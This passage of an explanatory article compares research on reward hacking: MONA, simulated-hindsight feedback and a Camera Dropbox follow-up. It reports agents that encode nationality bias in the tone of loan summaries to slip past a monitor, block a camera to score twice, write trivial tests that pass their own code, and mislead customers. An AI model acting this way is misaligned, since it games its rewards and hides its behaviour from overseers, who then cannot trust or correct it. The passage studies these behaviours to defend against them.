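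In another experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the recorded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.

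The ordinary agent did better than that without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For an applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described her debt as very low if she was Welsh, but described the same figures as leaving her very little to spare if she was English. Changing the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's, which was about 0.4.

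Farquhar and colleagues describe the ordinary agent as evading the monitor, but a run in which they mistakenly rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality casts some doubt on this. The agent still conveyed nationality through tone, and they suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention it. Although the monitor failed to catch the bias, it may not have caused the agent to hide it.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In theory, MONA doesn't reduce performance if the overseer's approval of each action equals the true value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, but an overseer who knew that value would hardly need the agent. Farquhar and colleagues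 recommended against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could still notice and correct.

### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval in the loan experiment by letting another model finish the task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model, had it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to that model through tone, even though it was still learning from one step at a time.

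They rank the ways of constructing approval by how much it depends on results. In the safest, which depends on them least, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only steps that would help. In the main experiments, approval instead estimated how useful a step would be if the agent continued. In versions that depend more on results, overseers complete the task in a simulator or let the agent do it. If overseers use the real environment and the real reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues' method resembles the simulator versions, since a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice before anyone scores it.

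In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to learn an approval signal that does not depend on results. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game from the MONA paper in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Heath confirmed from the published data that the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

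That agent's approval came from calculating the ideal behavior. When Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, the best agent still never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to hack the reward. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe, or that it can't work.

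### What each agent could influence

Liang and colleagues' results and Farquhar and colleagues' results are compatible, because their agents could influence different things.

| Task | Influence on the judge's expectations | Influence on the recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Padding or repeating steps, if the judge is a learned model | None, because the answer key is fixed |
| Shopping advice | False claims about products | Hiding better products from the customer |
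| Coding | Tests that look correct one at a time | Choosing the tests that measure the program |
| Loans | Conveying nationality in a neutral-looking summary | None, but the records are biased |
| Boxes and camera | None, because the researchers calculated the approval | Blocking the camera |

The shopping chatbot could easily mislead a customer who had no other source of information, but it couldn't change a television's resolution, so waiting for the outcome helped. The coding agent wrote the tests that would measure its own work, so a judge who waited would only have seen the program pass. Some Wells Fargo employees similarly opened the accounts that counted towards their sales targets. In ALFWorld, where training on scores from whole runs worked best, the agent had no obvious way to falsify the simulator's record.

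In the loan experiment, by contrast, nobody tampered with the outcome. The records rewarded discrimination from the start, and an agent that learned from them accurately would discriminate. So before developers decide to wait for an outcome, they also have to ask whether they would want the agent to achieve it by any means available.

Each method would probably fail on the other's task. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step reward hacks, and a false claim about a television takes only one step. Their analysis also shows that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well, which is the problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve. Under Liang and colleagues' method, an evaluator who learned that a program had passed all ten of its tests would prefer the trivial tests to the varied ones, unless the simulation included tests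 that the agent hadn't written.

The two groups disagree about more capable systems. Liang and colleagues expect simulated hindsight to improve as world models become more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger agents to find strategies that defeat any feedback based on results, and think it safer to combine foresight with better ways of helping overseers evaluate single steps. Who is right depends partly on whether simulators' errors shrink faster than agents learn to exploit them, which neither group's experiments test.

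A company training the maintenance agent can avoid part of the problem by collecting evidence that the agent can't influence. Suppose the agent can hide every loss from the owner, but an auditor checks one deletion in ten, chosen at random, against a backup list that the agent can't edit. If there is no backup, the auditor enters -400 without waiting for anyone to miss the data. That makes n = 0.1, so deleting scores 10 - 2.05 = 7.95, just below the 8 for asking. Checking one deletion in five would lower the score for deleting to 5.9.
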